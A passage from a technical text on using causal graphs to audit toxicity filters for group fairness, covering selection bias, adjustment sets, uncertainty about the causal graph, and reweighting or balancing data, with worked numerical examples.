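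Bareinboim and colleagues discuss a graph with this problem, in which a variable separates the outcome from selection, but adjusting for it is "improper" because it comes after the treatment. Their other formula still works with outside data, because it weights each group by that group's own mix of severity. If a random sample showed the 80% and 50% shares, this formula would give 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 65 = 89% for the minority and 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 65 = 80% for the others. The adjustment formula uses the same mix for both groups, so it would give a gap of zero.

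This recovers the effect of the target only if nothing confounds target and severity. If crude authors also tend to target minorities, some of the 9 points reflects who writes the attacks on minorities, and the analyst also needs to hold the author's past hostility fixed.

Without outside data, the analyst can still ask the narrower question of whether changing the target would change the score of a comment with a given severity. Rohde and Hazlett show that analysts can estimate this kind of effect, called a controlled direct effect, from selected data when selection depends on a mediator. Their main example shows how the estimate can still be biased. Police records cover only people whom officers stopped, and officers' perception of race affects both the stop and the use of force. If something unrecorded, such as how a person behaved, also affects both, even the estimated direct effect of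 perceived race is biased. In comment data, an author's mood could play that role if it makes a comment both cruder and more sarcastic and the filter reacts to the sarcasm.

### Which paths count as unfair

The graph doesn't determine whether the 9-point gap is unfair. The filter catches more abuse of the minority because that abuse is cruder, and few people would object to a filter that catches crude abuse more reliably. In a test that compares texts by the author's group, the path group → dialect → score has the same structure. But most people would call a filter unfair if it flagged speakers of a dialect more often because of their grammar, even if it had no access to the author's group and treated identical sentences identically.

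In both cases, the identity attribute changes the text, and the text changes the score. But crudeness is a good reason to flag a comment, because it is part of what moderators want to detect, while grammar is not. Deciding whether an intermediate variable is a good reason takes a moral judgment about the filter's purpose, which more data would not replace.

Under counterfactual fairness, as defined earlier, every causal path from A is unfair, so a filter that reacts to severity fails the test whenever the target affects severity. Holding severity fixed tests a weaker standard, under which that path is acceptable. An analyst who does this should say so, because readers may otherwise mistake "no unfairness after adjusting for severity" for the result of a purely statistical correction, when it depends partly on a decision about which paths are acceptable.

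In Xu and colleagues' audits, a regulator makes this decision by specifying a causal graph and the legitimate factors. The protected variables also include "redline variables", which are descendants of a protected attribute that can serve as proxies for it. Dialect would be an obvious redline variable in a test that compares groups of authors. Severity is a less clear case, because a score that treats direct phrasing as severe could partly measure dialect.

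When people disagree about a path, the analyst can report the comparison with and without adjustment. A platform learns more from seeing that a gap is 9 points overall and zero at equal severity than from either number alone. *Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Sample Selection Bias* (2025) combines the criterion of Correa and colleagues with an analysis of separate causal paths, and applies this to disparities in who gets listed for a liver transplant.

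### Running out of comparable comments

The adjustment formula requires a flag rate for each group at every value of Z that occurs in the population. This requirement is called overlap, or positivity. If the dataset has no comments about a group at one of these values, that rate can't be calculated from the data, even if Z is a valid adjustment set according to the graph.

This problem is worse with text than with a few columns of a table. Adjusting for 20 topics and five levels of severity creates 100 combinations, but the example dataset has only 120 toxic comments that target the minority. Many combinations would have no comments, and others would have only one. A larger dataset would fix this kind of shortage.

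Adjusting for a variable does not help if the variable reveals the group. For example, a slur that people use only for one group will appear in comments about other groups only by mistake. In a test by mention, the text usually contains the group's name, so any summary that keeps the name separates the groups completely. A summary without the name may still separate them through places, religious holidays or the names of politicians. In a test by author, a detailed enough description of grammar and spelling will leave few matching comments by speakers of different dialects.

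This limits how much the analyst can adjust for. A rich summary of the text is more likely to capture the story or quarrel that confounds the comparison, but also to identify the group. A coarse one, such as the article's section on the news site, keeps comparable comments for both groups but doesn't correct for differences between stories. The analyst could also keep only the kinds of comment that occur for both groups. The result would then apply only to those comments, which may be the least distinctive things people write about either group.

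Selection can remove overlap that exists in the population. If readers had reported none of the veiled attacks on other groups, instead of 10%, the dataset would show a 95% catch rate for explicit comments in both groups and a 65% rate for veiled attacks on the minority, but no rate for veiled attacks on other groups. Half of all toxic comments on the site are veiled, so the analyst could not tell whether the filter treats the groups alike for that half. Knowing how common veiled comments are would not help, because the analyst would still have no data on how often the filter catches veiled attacks on other groups.

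## Justifying an adjustment set when the causal graph is uncertain

Whether severity belongs in an adjustment set depends on whether the target of a comment affects how severe it is. The examples so far assumed an answer, but with real comments the analyst has to argue for one. A colleague who draws one arrow in the graph differently may adjust for different variables and reach a different conclusion about the same filter.

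### Why more comments do not help

Suppose an analyst knows whether each comment mentions a group, how harsh it is and whether moderators removed it. All three are associated, but among equally harsh comments, mention and removal are unrelated. Three graphs produce this pattern:

- mention → harshness → removal
- mention ← harshness → removal
- mention ← harshness ← removal

The third graph can be ruled out, because removal comes after the comment. The other two are plausible. People may write more harshly once they mention the group, or angry people may be more likely to mention it. An analyst measuring the effect of mention on removal should not adjust for harshness in the first graph, where it is a mediator, but should adjust for it in the second, where it is a confounder. The two graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply the same independences, so collecting more comments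 would not show which one is correct.

The data can rule out some graphs. For example, if mention and harshness both caused removal and were otherwise unconnected, they would be unrelated until the analyst held removal fixed, a pattern that none of the three graphs above implies. But the data often can't determine whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator, which is the decision an analyst most needs to make. VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, concludes that even automated variable selection needs someone to decide first which variables could be confounders. A popular shortcut keeps a variable if adjusting for it changes the estimate by more than 10%, but adjusting for a mediator or a collider can change the estimate just as much.

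In *Confounder Selection*, a review of the competing rules, Guo, Lundborg and Zhao (2022) add that observational data cannot verify the condition that makes an adjustment set valid. Algorithms that learn a graph from data don't solve this problem, because they also require strong assumptions, such as faithfulness or the absence of hidden variables.

### What counts as evidence for an arrow

The knowledge has to come from outside the table of comments. For comment data there are roughly six sources of it.

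| Evidence | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Whether an arrow exists, for the comments and people tested | Other comments and other people |
| Sampling code | Which variables decided inclusion at that step | Deletions and reports before the code ran |
| Time order | That no arrow runs from a later event to an earlier one | Whether the earlier event had any effect |
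| Annotation instructions | What raters could see | Whether raters did as they were told |
| Platform rules | What moderators should act on | What they do act on |
| Expert testimony | Which variables and arrows to consider | Whether an arrow is really absent |

Omitting an arrow from a causal graph is a stronger claim than drawing one, so the most valuable evidence shows that an arrow is absent. Time order provides much of this evidence with little effort. An article exists before the comments under it, so no comment can have influenced the article's topic. Time order is of little use within a comment, because the writer produces the target, severity and sarcasm at the same time. VanderWeele describes the same difficulty with exercise and body mass index. Weight may affect how much people exercise, exercise affects weight, and a survey that measures both on one day can't separate the two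 effects. The remedy is to use weight from an earlier wave of the survey. For comments, the equivalent is to measure a commenter's hostility in last month's posts instead of in the comment under test, which requires user IDs.

Annotation instructions are better evidence of what raters saw than of how they judged it. If the raters' screen showed only the text, the author's group can affect the label only through the text, so the analyst can confidently leave out the direct arrow from group to label. But an instruction to ignore which group a comment is about doesn't show that raters followed it. Similarly, a platform policy that moderators remove slurs "regardless of target" describes an intention, and a log of removals would be better evidence of what moderators do.

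Sampling code is the best evidence about selection, since a script that draws comments by keyword and date cannot have selected on anything else. But the code covers only one stage of selection. Even a random draw may come from an archive from which moderators had already removed comments.

Only an experiment can establish an arrow directly. To learn whether the target affects the label, a researcher can give raters the same comments with the target changed at random and compare the labels. To learn how reporting skews a dataset, a platform can draw a random sample of all comments, reported or not. A large platform can afford both, and I expect a few hundred swapped comments to give better evidence about the graph than further argument would.

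Experts are good at naming variables that everyone else forgot. Moderators, for example, know which groups have organised volunteers reporting abuse, and members of a group know which slurs its members use in a friendly way. Experts are less reliable when they say that no other variables matter.

### Two questions for each variable

Several rules for choosing an adjustment set can be used without a complete graph. One is to adjust for everything that precedes the attribute, and another is to adjust only for common causes of the attribute and the outcome. VanderWeele shows how each can fail, and both failures are easy to reproduce with comment data.

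The first rule can include a collider in the adjustment set. Suppose authors' politics affect whom they write about, their argumentativeness makes their comments harsher, and either trait can lead them to subscribe to a politics newsletter that doesn't itself affect what they write. The subscription precedes the comment, so the rule includes it, but adjusting for it opens the path target ← politics → subscription ← argumentativeness → harshness → score. The second rule can exclude a useful variable. Suppose a news story affects the target and also makes the thread more heated, which makes comments harsher. If the story is unrecorded, adjusting for how heated the thread is would still block the path through the story, but the rule excludes this variable because it isn't a common cause.

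VanderWeele and Shpitser (2011), in *A new criterion for confounder selection*, proposed the disjunctive cause criterion. Under this rule, the analyst adjusts for every variable that precedes the attribute and is a cause of the attribute, the outcome, or both. The rule correctly drops the newsletter and keeps the heat of the thread. If any subset of the recorded variables is enough to control confounding, the set the rule selects is also enough, whatever arrows connect those variables to one another.

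VanderWeele later made two amendments. First, an analyst should drop any variable known to affect the outcome only through the attribute (an "instrument"), because adjusting for it can amplify any remaining confounding. For example, a randomly shown prompt inviting a site's readers to discuss immigration might be an instrument if it changed only the subject they discussed. Second, the analyst should adjust for stand-ins for unrecorded common causes, such as the section of the news site when the story itself isn't recorded. This usually reduces bias, but not always.

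The guarantee applies only if the recorded variables contain a sufficient adjustment set. Guo and colleagues point out that checking this can take far more knowledge than answering the two questions. If the variables don't contain a sufficient set, the criterion can leave more bias than adjusting for every earlier variable would.

It also covers confounding only. Consider a dataset in which topic affects both target and wording, and comments enter according to their target and their label. The criterion selects topic, and severity too if the analyst treats severity as settled before the target. It never selects the label, which comes after the attribute and causes neither the target nor the score. In a random sample that is correct. In the selected data, this path is open:

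target → S ← label ← insults → score

If nobody recorded the insults, only the label can block the path. The recorded variables then contain a valid adjustment set, {topic, severity, label}, but the criterion does not select it. Also adjusting for every other cause of selection would solve the problem here, but that rule fails if the target affects the label, as the third analyst below believes.

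### Drawing only the part of the graph that matters

The disjunctive rule starts from a fixed list of recorded variables. Guo and Zhao (2023), in *Confounder selection via iterative graph expansion*, start from nothing except the attribute and the outcome, joined by a dashed line that stands for possible confounding. The procedure then puts three questions to someone who knows the subject, about one dashed line at a time:

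1. Do these two variables have a common cause whose effect on each of them bypasses the variables already chosen?
2. If so, is that cause recorded?
3. If it isn't, which recorded variables carry all of its effect on one of the two?

Each answer removes a dashed line and may add variables. Any new variable starts with dashed lines to all the others. The procedure stops when no chain of lines connects the attribute to the outcome.

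Guo and Zhao illustrate the procedure with a "butterfly" graph, which can be adapted to comments. The heat of a thread affects both whom people attack and how harshly they write, and so the score. A news story affects the heat and the target, while a late hour affects the heat and the harshness. The expert is first asked what confounds the target and the score, and names heat. The expert then names the hour as a confounder of heat and the score, but can think of nothing that confounds the hour and the score. No open confounding path now remains between the target and the score, so the adjustment set is {heat, hour}. Adjusting for heat alone would have failed because heat is a collider between the story and the hour.

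The expert never had to mention the news story, say how any confounder affects another, or know what d-separation is. Guo and Zhao prove that every set the procedure returns is sufficient if all the expert's answers are correct. They also prove that it finds every minimal sufficient set if the expert also lists all the minimal answers at each step. On a published graph about warming up and sports injuries, it finds seven minimal sufficient sets, so before collecting data, researchers can choose the one whose variables are easiest to measure.

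These three questions also don't cover selection bias, because they concern common causes, whereas selecting comments into a dataset creates associations through a common effect. An analyst can answer all three correctly for a dataset of reported comments and still choose an adjustment set that leaves the path target → S ← label open. The analyst has to ask separately what determined whether a comment was included, and then check whether the chosen set leaves any path through selection open.

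### Three analysts and one dataset

Three analysts test the same filter for differences by target. They agree that an article's topic influences whom a comment targets, how severe it is and whether it contains an insult. They agree that severity and insults affect both the label and the score, and that the target doesn't affect either of them. The dataset records topic, severity and label, but not insults. The analysts want to know whether the target changes the score through the group's name. They disagree about the rest:

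- Graph 1: target and label affect selection.
- Graph 2: severity affects selection as well.
- Graph 3: as in Graph 2, and the target also affects the label, because raters judge a mild remark more strictly when it is about a minority.

In Graph 1, the paths to block are target ← topic → wording → score and target → S ← label ← wording → score. Topic blocks the first and the label blocks the second. Holding the label fixed also makes severity and insults dependent, since both cause it, but any path this opens to the target runs through topic, which is also held fixed. The set {topic, label} is therefore valid, and it remains valid if severity is added.

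Graph 2 adds the path target → S ← severity → score, which remains open when the analyst adjusts only for topic and label. Adjusting for severity as well closes this path. It also closes target → S ← severity → label ← insults → score, which is open only because the analyst adjusts for the label. So {topic, label, severity} is valid under both graphs.

Graph 3 adds the path target → label ← insults → score. The label is a collider on this path, so adjusting for it opens the path. Leaving the label out doesn't help, because selection is an effect of the label and the dataset contains only selected texts, so the path is already open. Only adjusting for the insults could block it, and nobody recorded them, so no set of recorded variables works.

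Recording more of the wording would help in principle, but it would soon leave too few comparable comments.

An invented example shows how much uncertainty about the graph can matter. Under one topic, a minority and everyone else each receive 100 severe and 200 mild comments, and half the mild ones contain an insult. The filter flags every severe comment and every mild one with an insult, whoever the target is. Raters label all severe comments toxic, along with 80% of mild comments that contain an insult and 20% of those that don't. The collector takes 60% of toxic comments about the minority, 20% of other toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones. In Graph 2, the collector takes 60% of severe comments about everyone else too. In Graph 3, raters also label 60% of mild, insult-free comments about the minority as toxic.

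The table gives the minority's flag rate minus everyone else's, in percentage points. The correct answer is zero throughout.

| Held fixed | Graph 1 | Graph 2 | Graph 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic and severity (mild comments) | +11 | +11 | −4 |
| Topic and label (toxic comments) | 0 | −5 | −20 |
| Topic, label and severity (mild toxic comments) | 0 | 0 | −23 |

If only the first two graphs are plausible, the analysts don't have to agree on which is right. They can adjust for all three variables and report one result that both accept. This is the best outcome when the graph is uncertain, and it is more common than one might expect, because the same adjustment set is often valid whichever analyst is right about the disputed arrows.

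If Graph 3 is true (the last column), the first analyst reports −20 and the second −23. Both results are wrong for the same reason, though a reader might mistake their closeness for robustness. A range of results is informative only if it covers every plausible graph, including those under which the effect cannot be estimated from the dataset. The correct entry for the third analyst is therefore "unresolved", reported next to the other two numbers.

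The dataset can test Graph 1, which implies that target and severity are unrelated among toxic comments under the same topic. With the numbers above, half the toxic comments in each group would be severe under Graph 1. Under Graph 2, the shares would be 50% for the minority and 75% for everyone else, and observing that difference would rule out Graph 1. Graphs 2 and 3 imply no independence among topic, target, severity and label, so no such check can distinguish them. A gap of −23 could come from a fair filter and raters who treat targets differently, or from an unfair filter and raters who treat them the same.

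Outside evidence could show whether Graph 2 or Graph 3 is right. Suppose raters see the same mild, insult-free remarks with the target swapped. Under Graph 2 they would call 20% toxic whoever the target is, but under Graph 3 they would call 60% toxic when the target is the minority and 20% otherwise. With a random sample of the site, the analyst would not need to know which graph is right, since the filter flags 200 of the 300 comments in each group on the site and the analyst would need to hold only the topic fixed.

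### Learning the graph from data

If experts can't supply the causal graph, causal discovery algorithms might, by searching for graphs that fit the dataset. Several research groups have applied these algorithms to fairness, but *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination* (2024) notes that learned graphs often disagree with expert knowledge in complex domains and can lead to conflicting conclusions about fairness.

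Background knowledge improves the causal graphs that algorithms learn from data. Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt (2024), in *Combining Fairness and Causal Graphs to Advance Both*, sorted variables into three tiers. Sensitive attributes come first, and nothing outside their tier can cause them. The outcome comes last and causes nothing. All other variables are in the middle tier. They generated data from eight known graphs with 5 to 37 variables, drawing thirty samples at each of three sizes (500, 1,000 and 10,000 cases), and checked how much of each graph three algorithms recovered with and without the tiers. The figures below are percentages of the number of true arrows.

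| Algorithm | Correct arrows, without and with tiers | Wrong arrows, without and with tiers |
|---|---|---|
| PC (independence tests) | 54 → 55 | 33 → 22 |
| Hill climbing (searches for the best-scoring graph) | 58 → 73 | 38 → 19 |
| LiNGAM (fits equations with noise terms) | 52 → 69 | 98 → 68 |

Even the best combination missed about a quarter of the true arrows and added one false arrow for every five true ones, on data the researchers had generated from a graph. One wrong arrow can change an adjustment set. *Causal Graphs and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Cohausz et al., 2025), a longer study of the same approach, also reports that background knowledge makes the learned graphs and the resulting fairness assessments more accurate. Knowledge about pairs of variables significantly improved the chances of identifying an effect in simulations from *On the Representation of Pairwise Causal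 Background Knowledge* (Fang et al., 2025).

Another approach is to keep many graphs instead of choosing one. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) notes that ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs, too many to go through by hand. Its method resamples the data, runs a discovery algorithm on each resample and collects every graph that is Markov equivalent to a result. For each graph, it works out what each person's record would have been with a different protected attribute and counts how often the classifier's prediction changes. The spread of these counts across graphs shows how much the fairness verdict depends on the graph.

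In a synthetic test with one attribute and two other variables, the method produced 327 graphs when the researchers gave it no background knowledge. Changing the attribute turned 21% of a logistic regression's negative predictions positive on average, with a 95% interval from 0 to 60%. When they specified that the attribute comes first, the average rose to 58%, with an interval from 50 to 67%. When they instead forbade the arrow from the attribute to the first variable, the average fell to 0.4%, with an interval from 0 to 7%. A narrow interval can therefore reflect the analyst's restrictions as much as the data.

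Real data showed the same dependence. On the 48,842 Adult census records, which Anthis and Veitch also used, the method without background knowledge pointed to no discrimination by sex, though with high uncertainty. When Valério and colleagues required age, native country, race and sex to precede all other variables, the method pointed to unfairness against women in the same records, with high confidence. They had added only a few facts about time order that nobody would dispute, yet this changed the result more than the choice of algorithm is likely to.

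In Florida court records, a similar ordering made the graph as a whole more certain but the part downstream of race less certain. Classifiers that predict reoffending still looked clearly biased. Changing a white defendant's race to Black switched between 27% and 42% of the "will not reoffend" predictions to "will reoffend", depending on the classifier.

*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) simplifies the problem by drawing arrows between clusters of variables and leaving the arrows inside each cluster unknown. Learning a graph over clusters takes far fewer independence tests. The direction of some arrows between clusters remains unknown, so the method lists possible adjustment sets, at least one of which is valid for the true graph, and trains a classifier to keep the largest gap across them small. Chikahara reports a better balance of fairness and accuracy than existing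 approaches on synthetic and real data.

An analyst can use the same idea in a test to rule out a gap, but not to establish one. If the list contains a valid set and the gap is zero for every set on the list, it is zero for the valid one. A large worst-case gap may come from an invalid set, so the analyst can't conclude from it that the filter is unfair. Chikahara ensures that the list contains a valid set by assuming no unrecorded confounders, but the third analyst's dataset has no valid set to list.

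### When three algorithms disagree about income

In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three discovery algorithms on the Adult data and looked for directed paths from race, sex, age and marital status to salary. PC found a direct arrow from sex to salary and several indirect paths through variables such as marital status and working hours. GES, which searches for the best-scoring graph, also found the direct arrow from sex but no path from race. FCI, which allows for unrecorded common causes, identified a directed path from only one of the four attributes, marital status.

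An auditor who had run only GES might have written that race does not affect income. Zanna and colleagues insist that this is a different claim from "this algorithm found no path from race in these variables". The Adult data contain nothing on inherited wealth or discrimination in hiring, so none of the three graphs could have explicitly shown a path through either.

Their remedy is a form called a Causal Card, which accompanies a fairness claim. It records the claim and its setting, the graphs considered, the assumptions and omissions that could change the answer, how well the finding holds across alternatives, its status, and what the institution did about it. The status is "stable", "assumption-sensitive" or "unresolved", and it applies to one claim rather than the whole graph. For the three analysts above, the card would list the gap by target as unresolved, with target → label as the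 arrow responsible and the swapped-target experiment as the way to settle it.

Treating "unresolved" as a legitimate result seems right to me, but I share Zanna and colleagues' concern that an institution that doesn't want to fix its filter can use uncertainty as an excuse. They argue that when the potential harm is serious, doubt may justify precaution instead of delay. They haven't tested whether anyone would use the cards as intended. They also offer no general rule for deciding which graphs are plausible enough to list, and most of the arguments will be about that.

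### From tables to comments

None of these experiments used text, and three differences make the methods hard to transfer.

The first is selection, since Valério and colleagues note that their algorithm assumes data without selection bias. In the earlier example of 10,000 comments, collection turned equal toxicity rates into 40% and 18%. Such an algorithm would find a strong association between target and toxicity in those comments and have to represent it with an arrow, which would reflect how the comments were collected.

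The second assumption is the order of the variables. The tiers put the sensitive attribute first, so no other variable can cause it. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) needs a similar assumption for its main result, that one can achieve counterfactual fairness with a partly known graph as if it were fully known. The assumption is reasonable in a test by author but not, as explained earlier, in a test by mention or target. There, the tiers would forbid the arrow topic → mention, which makes adjustment necessary.

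The third difference is that a census table already has a column for age, while a comment has no severity label until a person or a program assigns one, with some errors. In the earlier example of reported explicit and veiled attacks, the gap was zero at each level of severity. If the severity tags are wrong 20% of the time, the gap is about 4 points among comments tagged "explicit" and 7 among those tagged "veiled". An algorithm with enough data would then draw a false arrow from target to score.

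An analyst of comments can still list the plausible graphs, find the adjustment sets valid under each, compute the gap for each set, and record which arrows the verdict depends on. Clusters of variables may also carry over, since "everything about the thread" and "everything about the author" are easier to order than their individual parts.

Language models could help to draft the list. *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (Zanna and Sano, 2026) combines a model's answers with statistics to build a causal graph. The system chooses which pairs of variables to query the model about based on the strength of their statistical association and the model's own confidence. The model works from the variables' names and descriptions, so it can place age before income without any data. For comments, it could plausibly suggest confounders that an analyst forgot. It is less reliable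 on how one platform's moderators behaved in 2016 or which script drew the sample. I would use its answers to add arrows to the graph, but treat them as weak grounds for leaving one out.

### Can analysts pick the graph that gives the answer they want?

Experts disagree about causal graphs, so an analyst with several to choose from can pick the one that gives a convenient result. In the Graph 1 dataset above, an analyst who wants to argue that the filter over-flags comments about the minority can adjust for topic and severity and report a gap of 11 points, while one who wants to argue that it doesn't can also adjust for the label and report zero. Either can draw a plausible-looking graph to support the choice. On this view, a plain table of error rates is at least harder to manipulate.

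The comparison makes the plain table look better than it is, because reporting error rates by label amounts to adjusting for {label} alone, which is valid under some graphs and invalid under others. The analyst has still chosen a graph, but readers can't see it. The objection still stands, though, because analysts have less room for manipulation when they all make the same hidden choice than when each openly makes a different one.

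Preregistration leaves less room for this. The analyst writes down the graph, the adjustment set and the comparison before scoring any comments, so the result can't influence those choices. It works best with new data. Researchers have used Civil Comments for years, so anyone who has read the literature already knows roughly which groups show gaps there. Preregistration also doesn't stop an analyst from choosing a convenient graph in advance.

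Publishing the graph deals with that part of the problem. A critic who sees it can object that raters saw the group's name and that an arrow to the label is missing, which is much more useful than objecting that "the study is biased". Zanna and colleagues add that analysts may exclude implausible graphs but should give their reasons. A published graph also implies predictions. The first analyst's graph implies equal shares of severe comments among toxic ones, which anyone with the dataset can check.

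These checks can reject a graph but never confirm one. An analyst can avoid rejection by adding arrows, because a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies nothing that the data could contradict. But adding arrows leaves fewer valid adjustment sets, often none, so the result tends to be "unresolved" rather than a convenient verdict either way. To get a definite number, the analyst has to leave arrows out, and each omission is a claim that someone else can test.

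## Computing an adjusted comparison and testing its sensitivity to unmeasured bias

The simplest way to compute an adjusted comparison is stratification. The analyst sorts comments into strata, one for each combination of values of the adjustment variables, compares the groups within each stratum, and takes a weighted average of the differences. In the earlier example of reported comments, the filter caught 80% of toxic comments that target a minority and 87.5% of other toxic comments, but there was no difference within either the explicit or the veiled stratum.

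With real data, that estimate of zero would be uncertain. The example has only 100 veiled comments, so the 95% interval for the veiled difference runs from about −19 to +19 points. The interval for the equally weighted average of the two severity levels is narrower, at about ±10 points. An analyst with these 280 comments could rule out a very large gap at equal severity, but not one of 7.5 points.

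The best-known stratified comparison in the fairness literature is of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* reports that the university admitted 44.2% of 8,442 men and 34.6% of 4,321 women, but that the rates did not differ significantly within departments. The statistician William Kruskal objected that an unrecorded factor might affect both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Department would then be a collider, and stratifying by department could hide discrimination or make it appear where there was none.

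The paper's test allows for such a hidden cause. For each department, it computes the share of each sex that applied there and was admitted, and keeps the larger share. It does the same for those who applied there and were rejected. If sex has no direct effect on admission, the two shares add up to at most 1. A sum above 1 is evidence of discrimination even with a hidden cause, but when there are many departments the shares are small, so the test can detect only extreme cases.

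### Reweighting the whole dataset

Stratification becomes awkward when the control variable has many values. Pfohl and colleagues use weights instead. Let V be the control variable and m a performance measure for one comment, such as whether the filter caught it. Each comment in the dataset, whichever group it belongs to, gets a weight proportional to P(A = a | V), the probability that a comment with its value of V belongs to group a. The weighted average of m is M_a, and the test statistic is

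T_a = (average of m in group a) − M_a

The weights give the whole dataset the same mix of V as group a, so T_a compares the group with a population that resembles it in V. The table shows this calculation for the toxic comments in the severity example, with severity as V and the minority as group a.

| | Explicit | Veiled |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments in the dataset | 180 | 100 |
| Share that target the minority (the weight) | 1/3 | 3/5 |
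| Weighted number of comments | 60 | 60 |
| Comments caught | 171 | 65 |
| Weighted number caught | 57 | 39 |

M_a is 96 out of 120, or 80%. The minority's catch rate is also 80%, so T_a is zero. Without the weights, the dataset's overall catch rate is 84%, so the filter would seem to protect the minority less well.

T_a is better for detecting a gap than for measuring it, because the population includes the group itself. The earlier filter catches only 45% of veiled attacks on the minority, compared with 65% of other veiled attacks. With equal weight on explicit and veiled comments, the gap between the groups is 10 points, but T_a is only −4 because attacks on the minority make up 60% of the veiled comments and pull the population average down.

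Testing whether T_a is zero is a test of the null hypothesis {R, Y} ⊥ A | V, where R is the filter's score. Its meaning depends on V:

| V | Null hypothesis | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Text, X | Y ⊥ A \| X | Identical texts are equally likely to have a toxic label in both groups |
| Label, Y | R ⊥ A \| Y | Equalized odds, applied to scores |
| Score, R | Y ⊥ A \| R | Calibration across groups |

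The first row assumes that the filter's only input is the text. The filter then gives identical texts identical scores, so a rejection is evidence about the labels or how the comments were collected, rather than about the filter. In a test by mention, this version cannot detect anything, because the text reveals the group. The weights are therefore all 0 or 1, M_a equals the group's own performance, and T_a is zero for every filter.

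Pfohl and colleagues' simulations mostly matched the theory. For models that didn't use the group, controlling for X removed performance differences in only two settings, one where the groups differed in their inputs but not in how inputs related to labels, and one where the inputs almost identified the group. Controlling for Y generally worked only where the groups differed in their share of positive labels and in nothing else, and again only for models that didn't use the group. Controlling for R worked where scores were calibrated within each group.

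They also used Californian census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether they were enrolled in public health insurance, and grouped people by race and ethnicity. The recorded inputs explained much of the difference in performance between groups for income, but generally not for insurance. Adding each person's group to the insurance model's inputs also improved its predictions for nearly every group, which is further evidence that the relationship between the original inputs and enrolment differed by group.

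Pfohl and colleagues warn that a poor model can pass these tests. If labels depend only on the text, the best possible filter satisfies the null hypothesis for V = X, but so does a filter that scores comments almost at random, or one that performs badly on a dialect because its training data contained little of it. Controlling for R has a similar weakness, since badly fitted models with severe fairness problems can still be calibrated across groups. The weighted result should therefore be reported alongside the ordinary error rates.

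### Undoing selection with known collection rates

Weights can also undo selection. If the analyst knows the probability that each kind of comment entered the dataset, dividing each kind's count by its probability restores the original count. In the severity example, readers reported 30% of explicit and 10% of veiled attacks on other groups. The 120 explicit comments in the dataset therefore stand for 120 / 0.3 = 400, and the 40 veiled ones for 40 / 0.1 = 400. The filter caught 114 of the explicit comments and 26 of the veiled ones, which stand for 380 and 260. The weighted catch rate is 640 out of 800, or 80%, the same as for the minority.

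Inverse-selection weighting removes the selection bias without holding severity fixed, which matters when the target itself affects severity. In the earlier variant where people are cruder towards the minority, weighting gives catch rates of 89% for the minority and 80% for the others. This recovers the target's 9-point effect, which no adjustment set could do from the dataset alone.

The result is only as accurate as the rates used to compute it. A collector's sampling script gives exact rates, but an analyst has to estimate readers' reporting habits and may be tempted to guess. The next table keeps the rate for explicit attacks on other groups at the correct 30% and varies the assumed rate for veiled ones.

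| Assumed reporting rate, veiled | Veiled comments restored | Catch rate, other groups | Minority's rate minus others' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 133 | 87.5% | −7.5 points |
| 20% | 200 | 85% | −5 points |
| 10% (correct) | 400 | 80% | 0 |
| 5% | 800 | 75% | +5 points |

It is easy to mistakenly guess 5% or 20% instead of 10%, and which group the filter seems to favour depends on that guess. Only the ratio between the explicit and veiled rates matters here, so the first row, which assumes equal rates, reproduces the unweighted result.

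Small rates also let a few unusual comments dominate the estimate, because a comment with a 1% chance of being collected counts as 100 comments. For this reason, Pfohl and colleagues avoid dividing by probabilities in T_a. They weight by P(A = a | V), which never exceeds 1.

### Balanced datasets are reweighted datasets

Many developers balance their data instead, so that every group has the same share of toxic comments. They may drop comments, duplicate them or weight them, but the effect is the same. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, write the weight for a comment with label y and attribute a as

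P(Y = y) × P(A = a) / P(Y = y, A = a)

In the earlier dataset, 40% of comments targeting a minority and 18% of the others were toxic. These weights change both shares to 24%. A filter that ignores the target would then flag 27% of each group, which removes the false 15-point parity gap. This correction is right if toxic comments are equally common in both groups in the population, but otherwise it also removes a real difference.

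Balancing a test set cannot change any group's error rates, because all comments with the same label and group get the same weight. In the severity example, the catch rates stay at 80% and 87.5%. Balancing a training set does change what the model learns, and Schrouff and colleagues tested whether it learns the right thing.

Their text experiment adapted Veitch and colleagues' tests on Amazon reviews. BERT predicted whether readers had found a review helpful, and meaningless suffixes on common words again served as the attribute. The researchers also added coloured noise to images of handwritten digits, with the noise as the attribute. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first on data like the training set and then on data where label and attribute are unrelated.

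| Task and training data | Like training | Unrelated | Unrelated, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, unbalanced | 93.7 | 71.7 | 38.0 |
| Digits, balanced | 87.1 | 88.0 | 83.6 |
| Digits, balanced, with a second spurious feature | 76.9 | 64.7 | 55.5 |
| Digits, balanced, with label and attribute mixed in one feature | 90.3 | 67.2 | 0.0 |
| Reviews, equal numbers of each label | 65.8 | 55.8 | 9.2 |
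| Reviews, balanced on label and attribute | 57.4 | 58.3 | 39.9 |

Balancing the reviews cut the equalized-odds gap from 0.54 to 0.06. Schrouff and colleagues consider the fall in accuracy from 65.8% to 57.4% a serious drawback, but part of the original model's accuracy came from exploiting the suffix. Where the suffix carried no information, the balanced model was slightly more accurate. With a penalty pushing it towards demographic parity, a model trained on the original reviews was more accurate than one trained on balanced reviews with the same penalty, which is better evidence against balancing.

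Whether balancing works depends on the causal graph. Classifying plain digits is an anti-causal task because the digit determines the image, and balancing works there if the association between label and attribute is purely spurious. It fails when a second feature is also correlated with the label, because the balancing doesn't account for that feature. It fails completely when the label and attribute both affect the same feature, as with a slur that is specific to one group and also makes a comment toxic.

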